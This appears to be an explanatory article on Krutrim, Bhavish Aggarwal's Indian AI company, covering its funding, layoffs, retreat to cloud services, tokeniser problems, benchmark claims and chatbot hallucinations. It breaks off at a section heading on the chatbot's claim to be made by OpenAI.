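# Krutrim: Bhavish Aggarwal's Indian AI company

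## The plan to build every layer of AI, its funding and the retreat to cloud services

Krutrim, whose name is Sanskrit for "artificial", is an artificial intelligence company in Bengaluru, India. The entrepreneur Bhavish Aggarwal founded it in 2023 to build language models for Indian languages, the chips to run them on and a cloud computing service to host them. Investors valued it at $1 billion in January 2024. In late 2025 it paused work on the models and chips, and it now sells cloud computing.

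Aggarwal had built large companies before Krutrim. He spent two years at Microsoft and co-founded the ride-hailing firm Ola Cabs with Ankit Bhati in January 2011, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Bhavish Aggarwal*. His later company Ola Electric, which makes electric scooters, listed on the stock market in 2024 at about $4.5 billion. That year, investors valued Ola Consumer, as the cab firm is now called, at around $2 billion. By the end of 2025 both companies and Krutrim were struggling, as Narayanan reported in *Ola's triple-unicorn ride runs into speed bumps* (2026). The press called Krutrim India's only AI unicorn (a start-up worth $1 billion or more) until June 2026, when its rival Sarvam AI also became one, as VCCircle reported in *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026).

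Aggarwal and the press have variously described Krutrim as building every layer of AI, making its own models, offering a chatbot faithful to India, and providing "sovereign" AI, which a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign firms or states. The plan to build every layer included the models, the chatbot and the sovereign AI.

### Altman's remark and the "full stack"

Aggarwal presents Krutrim as a reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At an Economic Times event in India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former Google executive, asked Altman about India's chances of building something like ChatGPT. Anandan asked whether three very clever Indian engineers with $10 million, rather than $100 million, could build something substantial, according to the account of the video in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only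 $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025).

Reports of the answer differ, mostly because they stop quoting at different points. Dixit (2023), *Taken out of context*, has the fullest version, which matches the video. Altman said "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", told his listeners not to try, and then said "it's your job to like try anyway". He added that he believed both things. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models trained on broad data so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. Within days Altman explained that he had meant competing on $10 million. In India in February 2025, he said that staying at the frontier was still expensive but that small reasoning models had become "doable" (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks*).

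Aggarwal took Altman's remark as a judgment on India. In a July 2024 interview, ANI's *One day, we'll say 'tumse nah ho payega'*, he put it in Hindi as "tumse na ho payega" ("you won't be able to do it") and said Indians would one day go to California and say the same. He also called the remark "genuinely wrong". But Krutrim is a poor test of what Altman actually said, because its first funding round alone raised five times the sum in Anandan's question.

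In the same interview, Aggarwal explained what he meant by building "the full stack". Krutrim would make AI models, run them on its own cloud in data centres in India, and design the chip for those data centres. Consumer applications would be the fourth layer. Krutrim would not build a fab, the factory that manufactures chips, and Aggarwal pointed to Nvidia, which has none either. Nvidia designs most of the world's GPUs, the processors developers use to train and run AI models. Aggarwal called the plan a "10-20 year vision" and said Krutrim would take the pieces "one by one".

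Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Take On ChatGPT* reports that Krutrim was already promising cloud infrastructure and chips alongside its first model when it launched in December 2023, so "retreat" doesn't describe its move to cloud services very well. Aggarwal told ANI that he wanted a model in ChatGPT's class "in about a year or so". The chip was due a year or so after that.

### What became of the chips, the models and Kruti

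Krutrim's boldest promise, and the one with the clearest deadline, was to deliver its own AI chip. In 2023 it had bought Bodhi Computing, a chip-design start-up founded by Intel veterans. In August 2024 Aggarwal announced that the first chip, Bodhi 1, would arrive by 2026 and a more powerful Bodhi 2 two years later, according to Kumar's *Krutrim to launch first AI chip in 2026*. TechPowerUp also listed Ojas, a small chip probably meant for Ola's vehicles, and Sarv-1, a general-purpose processor for cloud computing. The British chip designer Arm and a Canadian firm, Untether AI, were to help.

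Foreign foundries would have had to make the chip. In Outlook Business' *Unique Irony, India Design Imprint in Every Chip But No India Chip*, Aggarwal named Taiwan, Korea and the United States as possibilities but had not yet chosen a manufacturer. He also conceded that designing a chip from scratch was a "risky endeavour". During 2025 a Krutrim executive moved the target to 2027–28, according to Bhushan (2025), in *Krutrim's Layoffs Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch*. In late 2025, the company paused chip design altogether. Most of the people who came with Bodhi Computing have since left, including its co-founder Sambit Sahu, sources told Sil in *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*, a May 2026 article for the business site Inc42.

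Krutrim got further with its models and released some of them. Krutrim-1 and Krutrim-2 were general language models, and in February 2025 the company presented them together with models for images, speech and translation. It also opened part of the work to outside developers, but few used it. *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, a January 2026 investigation by Outlook Business, reported that the open models drew about a thousand downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, while popular ones drew millions. In September 2025 Krutrim was still working on a successor, Krutrim 3, but by May 2026 it had paused its language models too, according to Sil.

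Kruti, the consumer app, was the shortest-lived part of the plan. On 12 June 2025 it replaced the public chatbot that Krutrim had opened in February 2024. It was meant to answer questions and carry out tasks such as booking cabs (initially Ola cabs), ordering food and paying bills. At the launch the journalist Palak Agarwal (2025), in *Bhavish Aggarwal on Kruti launch*, noted the "tepid" reception of other Indian chatbots and wondered who would use this one. Bhavish Aggarwal told her that every AI company has to solve its own traction problem.

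Reports differ on how many people downloaded the app. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs* gives about 207,000 in September 2025, while Bhushan cited 270,000 from a market-data firm. The two look like the same number with its digits swapped, though it is hard to tell which is wrong. The Google Play store showed "over 100,000" on 13 December, which fits either figure, since Google displays only broad bands and counts only Android phones. Both figures are far below those for ChatGPT, which had more than 110 million users in India that September, and the Chinese app DeepSeek, which had passed 40 million by the end of March.

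Krutrim withdrew Kruti in April 2026, ten months after launch, with little announcement. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reported that Kruti's website returned a "site not found" message, while visitors coming through Ola's site saw a notice that the service was under maintenance and would return soon. In May, Sil treated Kruti as closed.

### Equity, debt and promises

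Indian companies count money in crore. One crore is ten million, so ₹100 crore is a billion rupees, or a little over $11 million at 2025 exchange rates. Headlines about Krutrim's funding mix up different kinds of sums.

Equity, the money investors paid for a share of the company, is the smallest and best documented part of Krutrim's funding. Matrix Partners India (now Z47), an early backer of Ola Cabs and Ola Electric, led a $50 million round in January 2024 that valued Krutrim at $1 billion. Vardhan, in *Ola Electric promoter pledges 2.43% stake to secure debt for Krutrim*, puts the total raised at about $75 million, which may include money from outside the January round. Krutrim denied reports that it was in talks to raise another $300 million, and no such raise has been confirmed. According to Sil, media reports put the company's spending at $4 million to $5 million a month. At that rate,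 $50 million would last ten months to a year.

Aggarwal raised debt for Krutrim with his own shares in Ola Electric as security. In November 2024 he signed an undertaking not to sell 48.3 million of them, 1.10% of the company, while certain Krutrim debentures (tradable loans) were outstanding, according to Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pledges Ola Electric Stake To Raise Debt For Krutrim*. In February 2025 Krutrim issued more debentures and he committed another 58.8 million shares. Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pledges Additional 5.88 Cr Ola Electric Shares For Krutrim Debt* puts the new total at 2.43% of Ola Electric, worth about ₹604 crore at that day's price. Aggarwal later replaced the undertakings with a full pledge, which gives lenders a claim on the shares if the borrower defaults.

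The loan was much smaller than the value of the shares. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal Pays ₹20cr Collateral to Prop Up Pledged Ola Electric Shares*, citing Bloomberg, put it at ₹250 crore. Scooter sales were weak and the stock fell below ₹50, so Aggarwal added about ₹20 crore in cash to reassure the lenders, though they had not demanded it. By December 2025 the pledge had grown to 3.93% of Ola Electric. Ola Electric (2025) told the stock exchange that he sold some of his shares that month, repaid a personal loan of about ₹260 crore and freed all the pledged stock. Deccan Herald's *Bhavish Aggarwal sells portion of stake in Ola Electric* says the borrowing had seed-funded Krutrim, so this looks like the same debt with some interest or a later addition.

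In February 2025 Aggarwal announced ₹2,000 crore (roughly $230 million) for Krutrim and a target of ₹10,000 crore by the following year. Accounts differ on whether the ₹2,000 crore had already been invested. Business Today's *Learning to walk before we can run* (2025) says he "has invested" it, and in June he also spoke of it as already spent, but Inc42's *Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees In Fresh Job Cuts* still described it as a plan in July 2025. The money reportedly came from his family office, the private firm that manages his wealth. None of these accounts establishes whether it went in as equity or loans, or whether it includes the debentures. If it did arrive in full, Aggarwal himself put in several times as much as outside shareholders did. Outlook Business found that the ₹10,000 crore had not materialised by the end of 2025, and industry insiders in its report blamed the lack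 of any product that had caught on.

### Job cuts and departures

Krutrim began cutting jobs in June 2025, the month it launched Kruti, starting with over a dozen posts. In July it laid off more than 100 people, most of them from a recently hired linguistics team of about 600. It cut about 50 more jobs in September, including those of transcribers and team leads for Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. The press counted around 200 job cuts for the year.

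The company called the July cuts a "strategic realignment" towards leaner teams. In September a spokesperson said the current phase of data annotation, the labelling and transcribing of material for training models, was complete. This explanation is partly plausible, because annotation comes in batches and a company needs fewer transcribers once a batch is finished. But a company that plans to train bigger models usually has more material to annotate, and Krutrim stopped training models within months.

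Former employees, however, told Outlook Business that Aggarwal kept changing the goal. One July (it must have been 2024, given when the app came out), he wanted the chatbot turned into a full assistant. The team worked long hours for 30 days, but by the time the product was ready he seemed to have lost interest. In early 2025 he became keen on Perplexity, an American search engine that writes out its answers, and wanted one like it. A former executive said this was awkward because such a product mostly needs engineers who can plug in existing open models, and Krutrim had hired people to train new ones.

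Deadlines were the other complaint. A senior executive in the cloud business left because, by his account, Aggarwal wanted to achieve in six months what had taken Amazon's cloud division about 25 years. Engineers described teams of 30 in which perhaps 15 were working while the rest served out their notice or looked for other jobs. There was little documentation and there were no regular meetings, so a new developer could spend nearly a month getting access to an internal software interface, which would take five or ten minutes elsewhere. About a dozen senior people left. Two of them, Rajesh Jayaram and Dinesh Mittal, had joined after long careers at Intel and stayed about a year. Sil also mentions allegations of a toxic workplace, which intensified after an engineer at the company died by suicide in May 2025.

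Most of these witnesses are anonymous and have left the company, so they may well hold grudges, and the Ola group declined to comment. But their account helps explain why the heads of engineering and cloud architecture quit. The company's explanation, that annotation work had finished, accounts only for the transcribers' job losses.

The headcounts don't fit together well. Sil's sources put the company at more than 550 people in August 2025 and 150 to 160 in March 2026. Even after a cut of about 100, a linguistics team of 600 in July is hard to reconcile with a company of about 550 in August, unless the August count left out many linguists who were contract workers. Headcount then fell by nearly 400 over the winter, far more than the layoffs the press reported for those months. Resignations probably account for much of the fall.

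In July 2026, Krutrim cut 20 to 25 jobs in product and engineering, its second round of layoffs that year after one in sales and operations, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026). That is about one in seven of the people it employed in March, or a larger share if headcount had fallen further by July. Krutrim did not confirm any numbers and said it periodically reviews its structure as priorities change.

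### The cloud business and its customers

Krutrim kept the cloud layer, along with a mapping service that competes with Google Maps. The Ola group was a customer for both from the start, since its cabs need maps and its companies need computing. Finding other customers was harder. Krutrim had no dedicated sales team when it launched the maps, so product managers made the sales calls. In June 2025 The Economic Times reported a lukewarm response to the cloud as well. According to Bhushan, users complained of poor documentation and immature technology, and some went back to Amazon and other established providers.

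In May 2026 Krutrim announced that cloud services were now its business. The announcement, carried in Rediff's *Krutrim's Strategic Pivot* (2026), still used the term "full-stack", but for a cloud service that Krutrim had built in-house. Two years earlier Aggarwal had used it for models, cloud and chips together. Other companies make the processors in this stack. Krutrim had planned a supercomputer around Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a customer quoted on its website, *India's AI-First Cloud Platform*, praises the price of renting Nvidia's A100.

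According to figures Krutrim released with the announcement, its revenue for FY26, the Indian financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, was about ₹300 crore, three times the year before. It also reported its first annual profit, which after tax was more than 10% of revenue, or over ₹30 crore. Cutting about 400 jobs must have helped. The company said it needed no more outside money, from its founder or anyone else.

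Much of Krutrim's ₹300 crore in FY26 revenue may have come from Ola companies. Sil, citing Krutrim's financial report, writes that they provided almost 90% of its FY25 revenue of ₹101.7 crore, which leaves about ₹10 crore from everyone else. If the same share held in FY26, outside customers paid about ₹30 crore. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026) repeats the company's claim of more than 25 enterprise clients. Across 25 clients, ₹30 crore would average ₹1.2 crore each, or around $135,000 a year, which is small for a company once valued at $1 billion.

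The 90% is an assumption for FY26. If the Ola companies had spent no more than in FY25, outsiders would have paid over ₹200 crore and Krutrim would have a proper independent business. The evidence suggests otherwise. Nine months into the year, Outlook Business found no significant external customers. Ola Electric was already on the cloud, and Ola Consumer was expected to follow. Krutrim had not named any new clients by the time of Sil's article, and if its count of 25 includes Ola companies, it has fewer than 25 external clients.

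On the 90% assumption, Krutrim's profit is about as large as everything its outside customers paid. Whether it makes money therefore depends on the prices it charges Ola companies, and Aggarwal is on both sides of those deals. A founder who had used the service told Sil that other businesses had little reason to choose it over Amazon, Microsoft or Google, except to save money in their early days.

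## The language models: training, tokeniser and test scores

Krutrim justified training its own models by arguing that foreign ones handle Indian languages badly. Part of the reason is that language models learn largely from web pages, few of which are in Indian languages. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its first model, reports that these languages make up about 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, though India has 18% of the world's people.

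Much of the text that does exist is repeated from page to page. In an earlier Krutrim paper, also titled *Krutrim LLM*, Kumar, Kakde and colleagues (2024) describe removing near-copies from the archive, which cut the number of Tamil documents from 22.3 million to 6.2 million. To find more text, the team ran text-recognition software on scanned books and newspapers.

Indian-language text is still scarce. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia produced about 2.83 trillion tokens of it, mostly by having a model translate English documents. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.) That total is larger than all the training data for Krutrim's first model, including the English text.

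### How a tokeniser cuts up Hindi

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenisers build this list by byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and find the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample. That pair becomes a new token, and the process repeats until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens and Indian scripts get few entries. Words in Indian scripts also take more steps to build, because an English letter takes one byte and a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three.

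The Hindi for "My house is near the river" is मेरा घर नदी के पास है (*merā ghar nadī ke pās hai*). Both sentences have six words, but the Hindi takes up 53 bytes (16 characters, counting vowel signs, and five spaces) and the English 26. A tokeniser that had learned no Hindi would need 53 tokens for the Hindi sentence, one per byte. At the average rates Kumar and colleagues measured, the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o would need about 10 tokens for the Hindi and 8 for the English, and Krutrim's would need about 8 for the Hindi. The true counts are probably a little lower because the words are short and common.

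Other Indian languages fare much worse. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) compares token counts for a 37-character sentence in Odia, the language of the state of Odisha. Shravan's tokeniser needed 21 tokens and one from the French company Mistral AI needed 99. None of the 131,072 entries in Mistral's vocabulary is in the Odia script, so the tokeniser splits every Odia character into its three bytes. A model takes longer to produce more tokens, and customers usually pay by the token.

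Krutrim trained a tokeniser on Indian text. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger vocabulary helped and that a larger text sample made almost no difference. Their first attempt picked up stray Chinese and French characters, so linguists removed these by hand and the team retrained it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, it beat GPT-4o's tokeniser in all ten Indian languages they compared, by a little in Hindi and by a factor of more than three in Odia. It did slightly worse in English because more of the vocabulary was given to Indian words.

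Shravan tested the tokeniser that Krutrim released and got worse results. It ranked seventh of 11 on Indian languages and needed 3.30 tokens per word in Hindi. The released version has a smaller vocabulary, of 70,000, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Kumar and colleagues measured 1.38 for Hindi at that size. The test texts don't explain it either. Shravan got 1.64 for Hindi with an OpenAI model that inherited GPT-4o's tokeniser, and Krutrim's paper gives almost the same figure, 1.62, for GPT-4o's tokeniser.

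A later Krutrim paper contains a likely explanation. Tokenisers first split text into chunks, and in ordinary byte-pair encoding no token can cross from one chunk to the next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, used a splitting rule that doesn't count Indian vowel signs as letters and so breaks words apart at each one. Under this rule the six-word sentence about the river falls into at least 14 pieces. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, tried the GPT-2 rule on a new tokeniser and got 3.47 tokens per Hindi word, against 1.36 with the rule from Meta's Llama 4. Their results with the GPT-2 rule follow Shravan's results for Krutrim-1 closely in one language after another:

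| Tokens per word | GPT-4o (Kumar and colleagues) | Krutrim, 2024 paper (Kumar and colleagues) | Krutrim-1 as released (Shravan) | New tokeniser with GPT-2 rule (Rana and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Hindi | 1.62 | 1.39 | 3.30 | 3.47 |
| Punjabi | 2.68 | 1.56 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Tamil | 3.16 | 2.30 | 6.73 | 6.53 |
| Malayalam | 3.37 | 2.71 | 7.35 | 7.08 |
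| Odia | 6.39 | 1.80 | 4.85 | 4.44 |

So the released tokeniser very probably uses the GPT-2 rule. It's less clear when the rule was introduced. If Krutrim trained its model this way, Hindi text took more than twice as many tokens as the 2024 paper implies. The company may instead have introduced the rule by mistake when it converted the files for release, in which case the public got a worse model than the one its engineers had tested.

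Rana and colleagues later built a much better tokeniser, which needs 1.23 tokens per Hindi word, partly because it turns frequent phrases, such as "in the morning", into single tokens. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters each, one with their tokeniser and one with Llama 4's. The model with the new tokeniser produced 169 tokens a second, compared with 118 for the other, and the two scored about the same on tests of English and Indian languages. Rana and colleagues did not test the tokeniser in larger models. According to Shravan, Krutrim had not made it available for download by May 2026.

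### Krutrim-1

Krutrim-1, the model behind the 2024 chatbot, has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Kallappa and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens, of which hundreds of billions were in Indian languages. It could take in 4,096 tokens at a time, which is nearly 3,000 words of Hindi at the rate in the 2024 tokeniser paper, but only about 1,240 at the rate Shravan measured. Krutrim later listed "limited context windows" among the chatbot's faults in *Say hello to Kruti*.

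Krutrim-1 has a standard design with 32 layers. In each layer, 48 attention "heads" work in parallel, weighing earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Groups of six heads share some of their stored data, which saves memory and speeds up answers. The model also uses a method called ALiBi, which gives less weight to tokens the further back they are and helps models handle longer texts.

The team first trained the model to predict the next word in the 2 trillion tokens, then continued training it on better and more specialised text. It recommends starting this second stage with a mix of about one quarter original data and three quarters new data, so that the model doesn't forget what it has learned. The team then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour wanted, such as translating, summarising and holding a conversation.

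Kallappa and colleagues report that training Krutrim-1 took 10^23 arithmetic operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Krutrim-1's 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which rounds to the reported figure.

The training run was modest. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and if Krutrim's ran at 40% of that, the run took roughly 70,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $210,000, or about 2% of the $10 million Anandan asked Altman about. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, which usually cost far more than the final run.

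### Krutrim-1's test scores

Kallappa and colleagues compared Krutrim-1 with Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with the same number of parameters, on 16 English tests. Krutrim-1 scored higher on 10, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, and lower on six. It got 6% of simple arithmetic questions right, against 16% for Llama 2. The reported averages are 0.569 for Krutrim-1 and 0.552 for Llama 2, but the 16 scores in the table average 0.561 and 0.545. A row may be missing, since the text mentions 17 tests at one point. Krutrim-1's lead is about the same either way.

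A narrow win over Llama 2 was a respectable result for a first model. But the team left out Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on the grounds that their developers had used far more computing power. That makes sense for judging how well Krutrim used its chips. But the computing power used in training doesn't matter to someone choosing a model, and Mistral 7B was about the same size and free to download.

The Indian-language results look much more impressive, but they have several problems. They mainly compare Krutrim-1 with GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Krutrim-1 scored higher in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. In judging whether a text was positive or negative, for example, the two tied at 0.96 in Hindi, but in Tamil Krutrim-1 scored 0.94 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.51.

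IndicCOPA is a test of common sense. Each question describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects, and the model has to pick the more likely one. Kallappa and colleagues scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, rather than with the obvious measure, the share of correct answers. They chose it because older measures miss paraphrases. For example, "Here is the footwear" and "Here are the shoes" get 0.86 from BERTScore and much less from the others. That is a good reason to use it for translations or summaries, but on a multiple-choice test a wrong answer can score highly by resembling the right one. Krutrim-1 scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on this measure, and GPT-3.5 between 0.70 and 0.77.

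Krutrim later tested the model again, and the model card for Krutrim-2 reports the results. The older model scores 0.51 on IndicCOPA, this time measured by the share of right answers, and guessing would give 0.50. It scores 0.65 at classifying texts as positive or negative, compared with at least 0.94 in every language in the paper. The paper's tests gave the model three solved examples first and the later ones gave none, which can matter a lot for a small model. But a model that understood the questions should do better than chance even without examples.

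The tables also contain mistakes. GPT-3.5 has the same seven scores for translation and for recognising paraphrases, from 0.72 in Bengali down to 0.34 in Telugu, although the first test uses BERTScore and the second uses accuracy. At least one row must be wrong. The paraphrase row is probably the copy, because according to the text Krutrim-1 did better than GPT-3.5 in every language except Bengali, but in the table it is well ahead in Bengali too. If so, the real GPT-3.5 scores for paraphrases are missing from the paper.

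Kallappa and colleagues also write that Krutrim-1 beat GPT-3.5 by more than 0.8 points at judging Tamil and Telugu texts, but their table shows leads of 0.43 and 0.42. They may have mixed up points and percentages, since Krutrim-1's Tamil score of 0.94 is 84% higher than GPT-3.5's 0.51. The lead is still large, but these slips and the later tests make the Indian-language results hard to rely on. Krutrim conceded when it announced its next model that Krutrim-1 had "left a lot to be desired".

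### Whose model is Krutrim-2?

Developers rarely build a model entirely from scratch, so whether a model is a company's own depends on what the company borrowed. A model's architecture is its design, including the number and width of its layers and how they connect. Developers publish and copy architectures freely. The weights are the billions of parameter values the model learns in training. A company that borrows only an architecture still has to do all the training, but if it also takes the weights, it starts with a model that already works.

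There is fairly good evidence that Krutrim trained Krutrim-1 itself. Kallappa and colleagues describe training the model's weights and report the data and computing power they used, although Krutrim tagged the model's files "mpt", after an open architecture from the American firm MosaicML.

Krutrim-2 has 12 billion parameters, and its model card describes it as "built on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture". Mistral NeMo, which Mistral trained with Nvidia, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The two designs match in every detail that can be compared. NVIDIA's *nv-mistralai / mistral-nemo-12b-instruct* lists 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and 32 attention heads for Mistral NeMo, and Krutrim gives the same numbers for its own model. Both models also have a vocabulary of 131,072 entries. The matching designs don't show whether Krutrim also used Mistral NeMo's weights,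 and Krutrim doesn't say in the card.

There are reasons to suspect that Krutrim-2 was built from Mistral's weights. Its vocabulary is the same size as Mistral's, which is odd for a new model from a company that had spent a lot of effort on tokenisers for Indian languages. A vocabulary of that size would make sense if Krutrim wanted to keep Mistral's weights, because a model's weights are tied to its tokeniser. The Krutrim-2 card also omits the number of training tokens and the computing power, both of which the Krutrim-1 paper gave.

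On the other hand, Krutrim describes its own pre-training in several stages, and 131,072 is a round number in computing (2^17) that other developers might choose. The short training period, December 2024 to January 2025, is also inconclusive, because at the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s could train a model of this size on 5 trillion tokens in about ten days.

It seems more likely than not that Krutrim reused Mistral NeMo's weights, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anyone with both sets of files could check by comparing them. Reuse would have been legal under Mistral NeMo's licence. Another Indian company, Sarvam AI, openly built its Sarvam-M on a Mistral model, which is named in the model card reproduced in NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*.

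If Krutrim also kept Mistral's tokeniser, it inherited the weakness in Odia, where Shravan measured 18.18 tokens per word. Krutrim could have fixed this without starting over. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that adding Indian-language entries to an existing model's tokeniser cut the average over eight languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18.

### How good Krutrim-2 was

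Krutrim-2 was much better than Krutrim-1. It got 80% of questions right on IndicCOPA, against 58% for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral NeMo, so Krutrim's training on Indian text clearly helped. On one test of translation from English into Indian languages, Krutrim-2 scored 0.45, against 0.33 for Mistral NeMo and 0.44 for GPT-4o. It was somewhat weaker than Mistral NeMo on general knowledge, scoring 0.62 against 0.72 on English trivia questions.

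Krutrim said Krutrim-2 matched models 5 to 10 times its size, which is true for some translation tests but not for English knowledge. It scored 0.63 on the widely used MMLU test, while Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.82. Firstpost repeated a claim that Krutrim-2 was close to perfect on Indian-language tests. According to the model card, it scored 0.95 at judging whether texts were positive or negative, but only 0.55 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where GPT-4o scored 0.75.

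The company also wrote a benchmark, BharatBench, because most Indian-language tests are translations of English ones and miss much of Indian culture. Krutrim reported that Krutrim-2 ranked in the top three of six models on five of the seven tasks. All five are scored with BERTScore, on which the stronger models' scores differ by only a few hundredths. The other two are scored by correct answers, and Krutrim-2 came fourth on both. In sorting texts into categories, it scored 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.89.

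Nearly all these scores come from Krutrim itself, and Shravan's tokeniser test is a rare outside check. Krutrim is also hard to compare with its Indian rivals. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report results on largely different tests, none of which has become a common standard.

### Kruti, the smaller models and Krutrim-3

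Kruti, the assistant app Krutrim launched in June 2025, combined Krutrim-2 with several open-weight models from other developers to keep costs down and serve more people. The app split requests into smaller tasks and gave them to agents, programs that each use a language model to do one job. The agents worked in turn or at the same time. A good answer from Kruti was therefore weak evidence for the quality of Krutrim-2, because another developer's model might have produced it.

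Krutrim also released more specialised models, including an image model, a text translator, a model that translates speech in Indian languages into text, and Vyakyarth, which turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers so that a search program can find others with a similar meaning. On AIKosh, the Indian government's library of AI models, the speech model has 164 downloads, Vyakyarth has 53, and Krutrim's page for Krutrim-2 shows 33. On Hugging Face, Krutrim-2 had 364 downloads in a month in spring 2025, soon after its release. Download counts leave out people who used the model through Krutrim's chatbot or cloud service.

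Krutrim-3 never got that far, as the company paused its language models before releasing it.

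## The chatbot's errors, its claim to be made by OpenAI, and its refusals

The public used Krutrim's models mainly through its chatbot, which opened in beta on 26 February 2024. CDO Magazine's *Kutrim AI Chatbot* (2024) reported that Aggarwal wanted an AI that was "Indian at heart" and true to the country's culture. He admitted that it would produce some hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but expected far fewer on Indian subjects than foreign chatbots produced. Users soon found that it got basic facts wrong, claimed to come from OpenAI and wouldn't discuss certain people and companies. Critics often treated these complaints as one, but factual errors don't show that a model came from OpenAI, and a chatbot may refuse a question that its model could answer.

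### False answers

NDTV (2024) collected some of the errors two days after the launch. Asked who won the 1983 cricket World Cup, the chatbot named the West Indies, the team India beat in the final. It gave the date as 15 October 2021. It also stated that Hillary Clinton had beaten Donald Trump in the 2014 US presidential election, and that China had won the 1983 World Cup by beating Australia. The questions that led to the last two answers contained a false assumption, which a good chatbot would have pointed out.

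It also struggled with questions that contained no trick, such as who killed Mahatma Gandhi and who was India's first woman prime minister (Bose, 2025, *Everyone’s asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI*). Analytics India Magazine reported in *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations* that the chatbot confused Assamese with Bengali and Marathi with Hindi, though the magazine had seen similar confusion in OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

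To show why India needed Krutrim's chatbot, Aggarwal posted screenshots in which ChatGPT described India before British rule as "not a single unified country in the modern sense", while Krutrim's chatbot answered that it was a country. In Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, the historian Aditya Mukherjee said Krutrim's answer was wrong, because even the Mauryan and Mughal empires didn't match today's India.

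Kallappa and colleagues at Krutrim found that the fine-tuned model gave false facts about 33% of the time on factual questions and accepted the false assumption in trick questions about 14% of the time. Screenshots can't show how often the chatbot was wrong, because people mostly share the funny failures. To reduce these errors, the team fine-tuned the model again to answer only from sources supplied with the question, point out mistakes in the question and decline when the sources didn't contain the answer. The chatbot used web search to find those sources.

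They then tried the chatbot on real questions from users. Some were plain factual questions, some were ambiguous or mistaken, and some asked for a piece of writing. A team marked each response as good, bad or no answer. The last two columns below follow from the published figures for right and wrong answers:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine 1 | 80.87% | 19.17% | about 0% | 81% |
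| Search engine 2 | 77.43% | 6.13% | 16.4% | 93% |
| Krutrim at launch | 68.67% | 18.93% | 12.4% | 78% |
| Krutrim, later version | 79.13% | 7.47% | 13.4% | 91% |

Search engine 1 answered nearly every question, so it had the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Search engine 2 declined about one question in six and was wrong least often. Krutrim's later version behaved much like search engine 2. Its share of unanswered questions rose by only one percentage point, so it didn't improve by declining more.

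The improvement over the launch version is large and probably real. The comparison with the search engines is weaker, because Kallappa and colleagues don't name the engines, give the number of questions, or say whether the markers, who worked for Krutrim, knew which system had written each answer. If there were 300 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

The percentages also look like plain averages over the three groups of questions. All eight end in 3 or 7, as averages of three one-decimal figures usually do, and rounding within the groups would explain why search engine 1's results add up to 100.04%. If they are plain averages, trick questions count as much as ordinary ones, however rarely people ask them, and the figures don't show the error rate that a typical user saw. The 33% also isn't directly comparable with the 18.93%, because it describes the fine-tuned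 model rather than the product at launch, perhaps on different questions.

Web search does little to improve the chatbot's reasoning. In early 2025, Candid.Technology's *Is Krutrim good enough to lead India into the AI age?* gave it a word problem about two people sharing a job. Krutrim answered 4 days, but the correct answer was 6. DeepSeek also got it wrong, while ChatGPT got it right. Krutrim reports that Krutrim-1 solved 7% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test and Krutrim-2 solved 71%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score rose from 49% to 59%, level with GPT-4o.

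### "Created by OpenAI"

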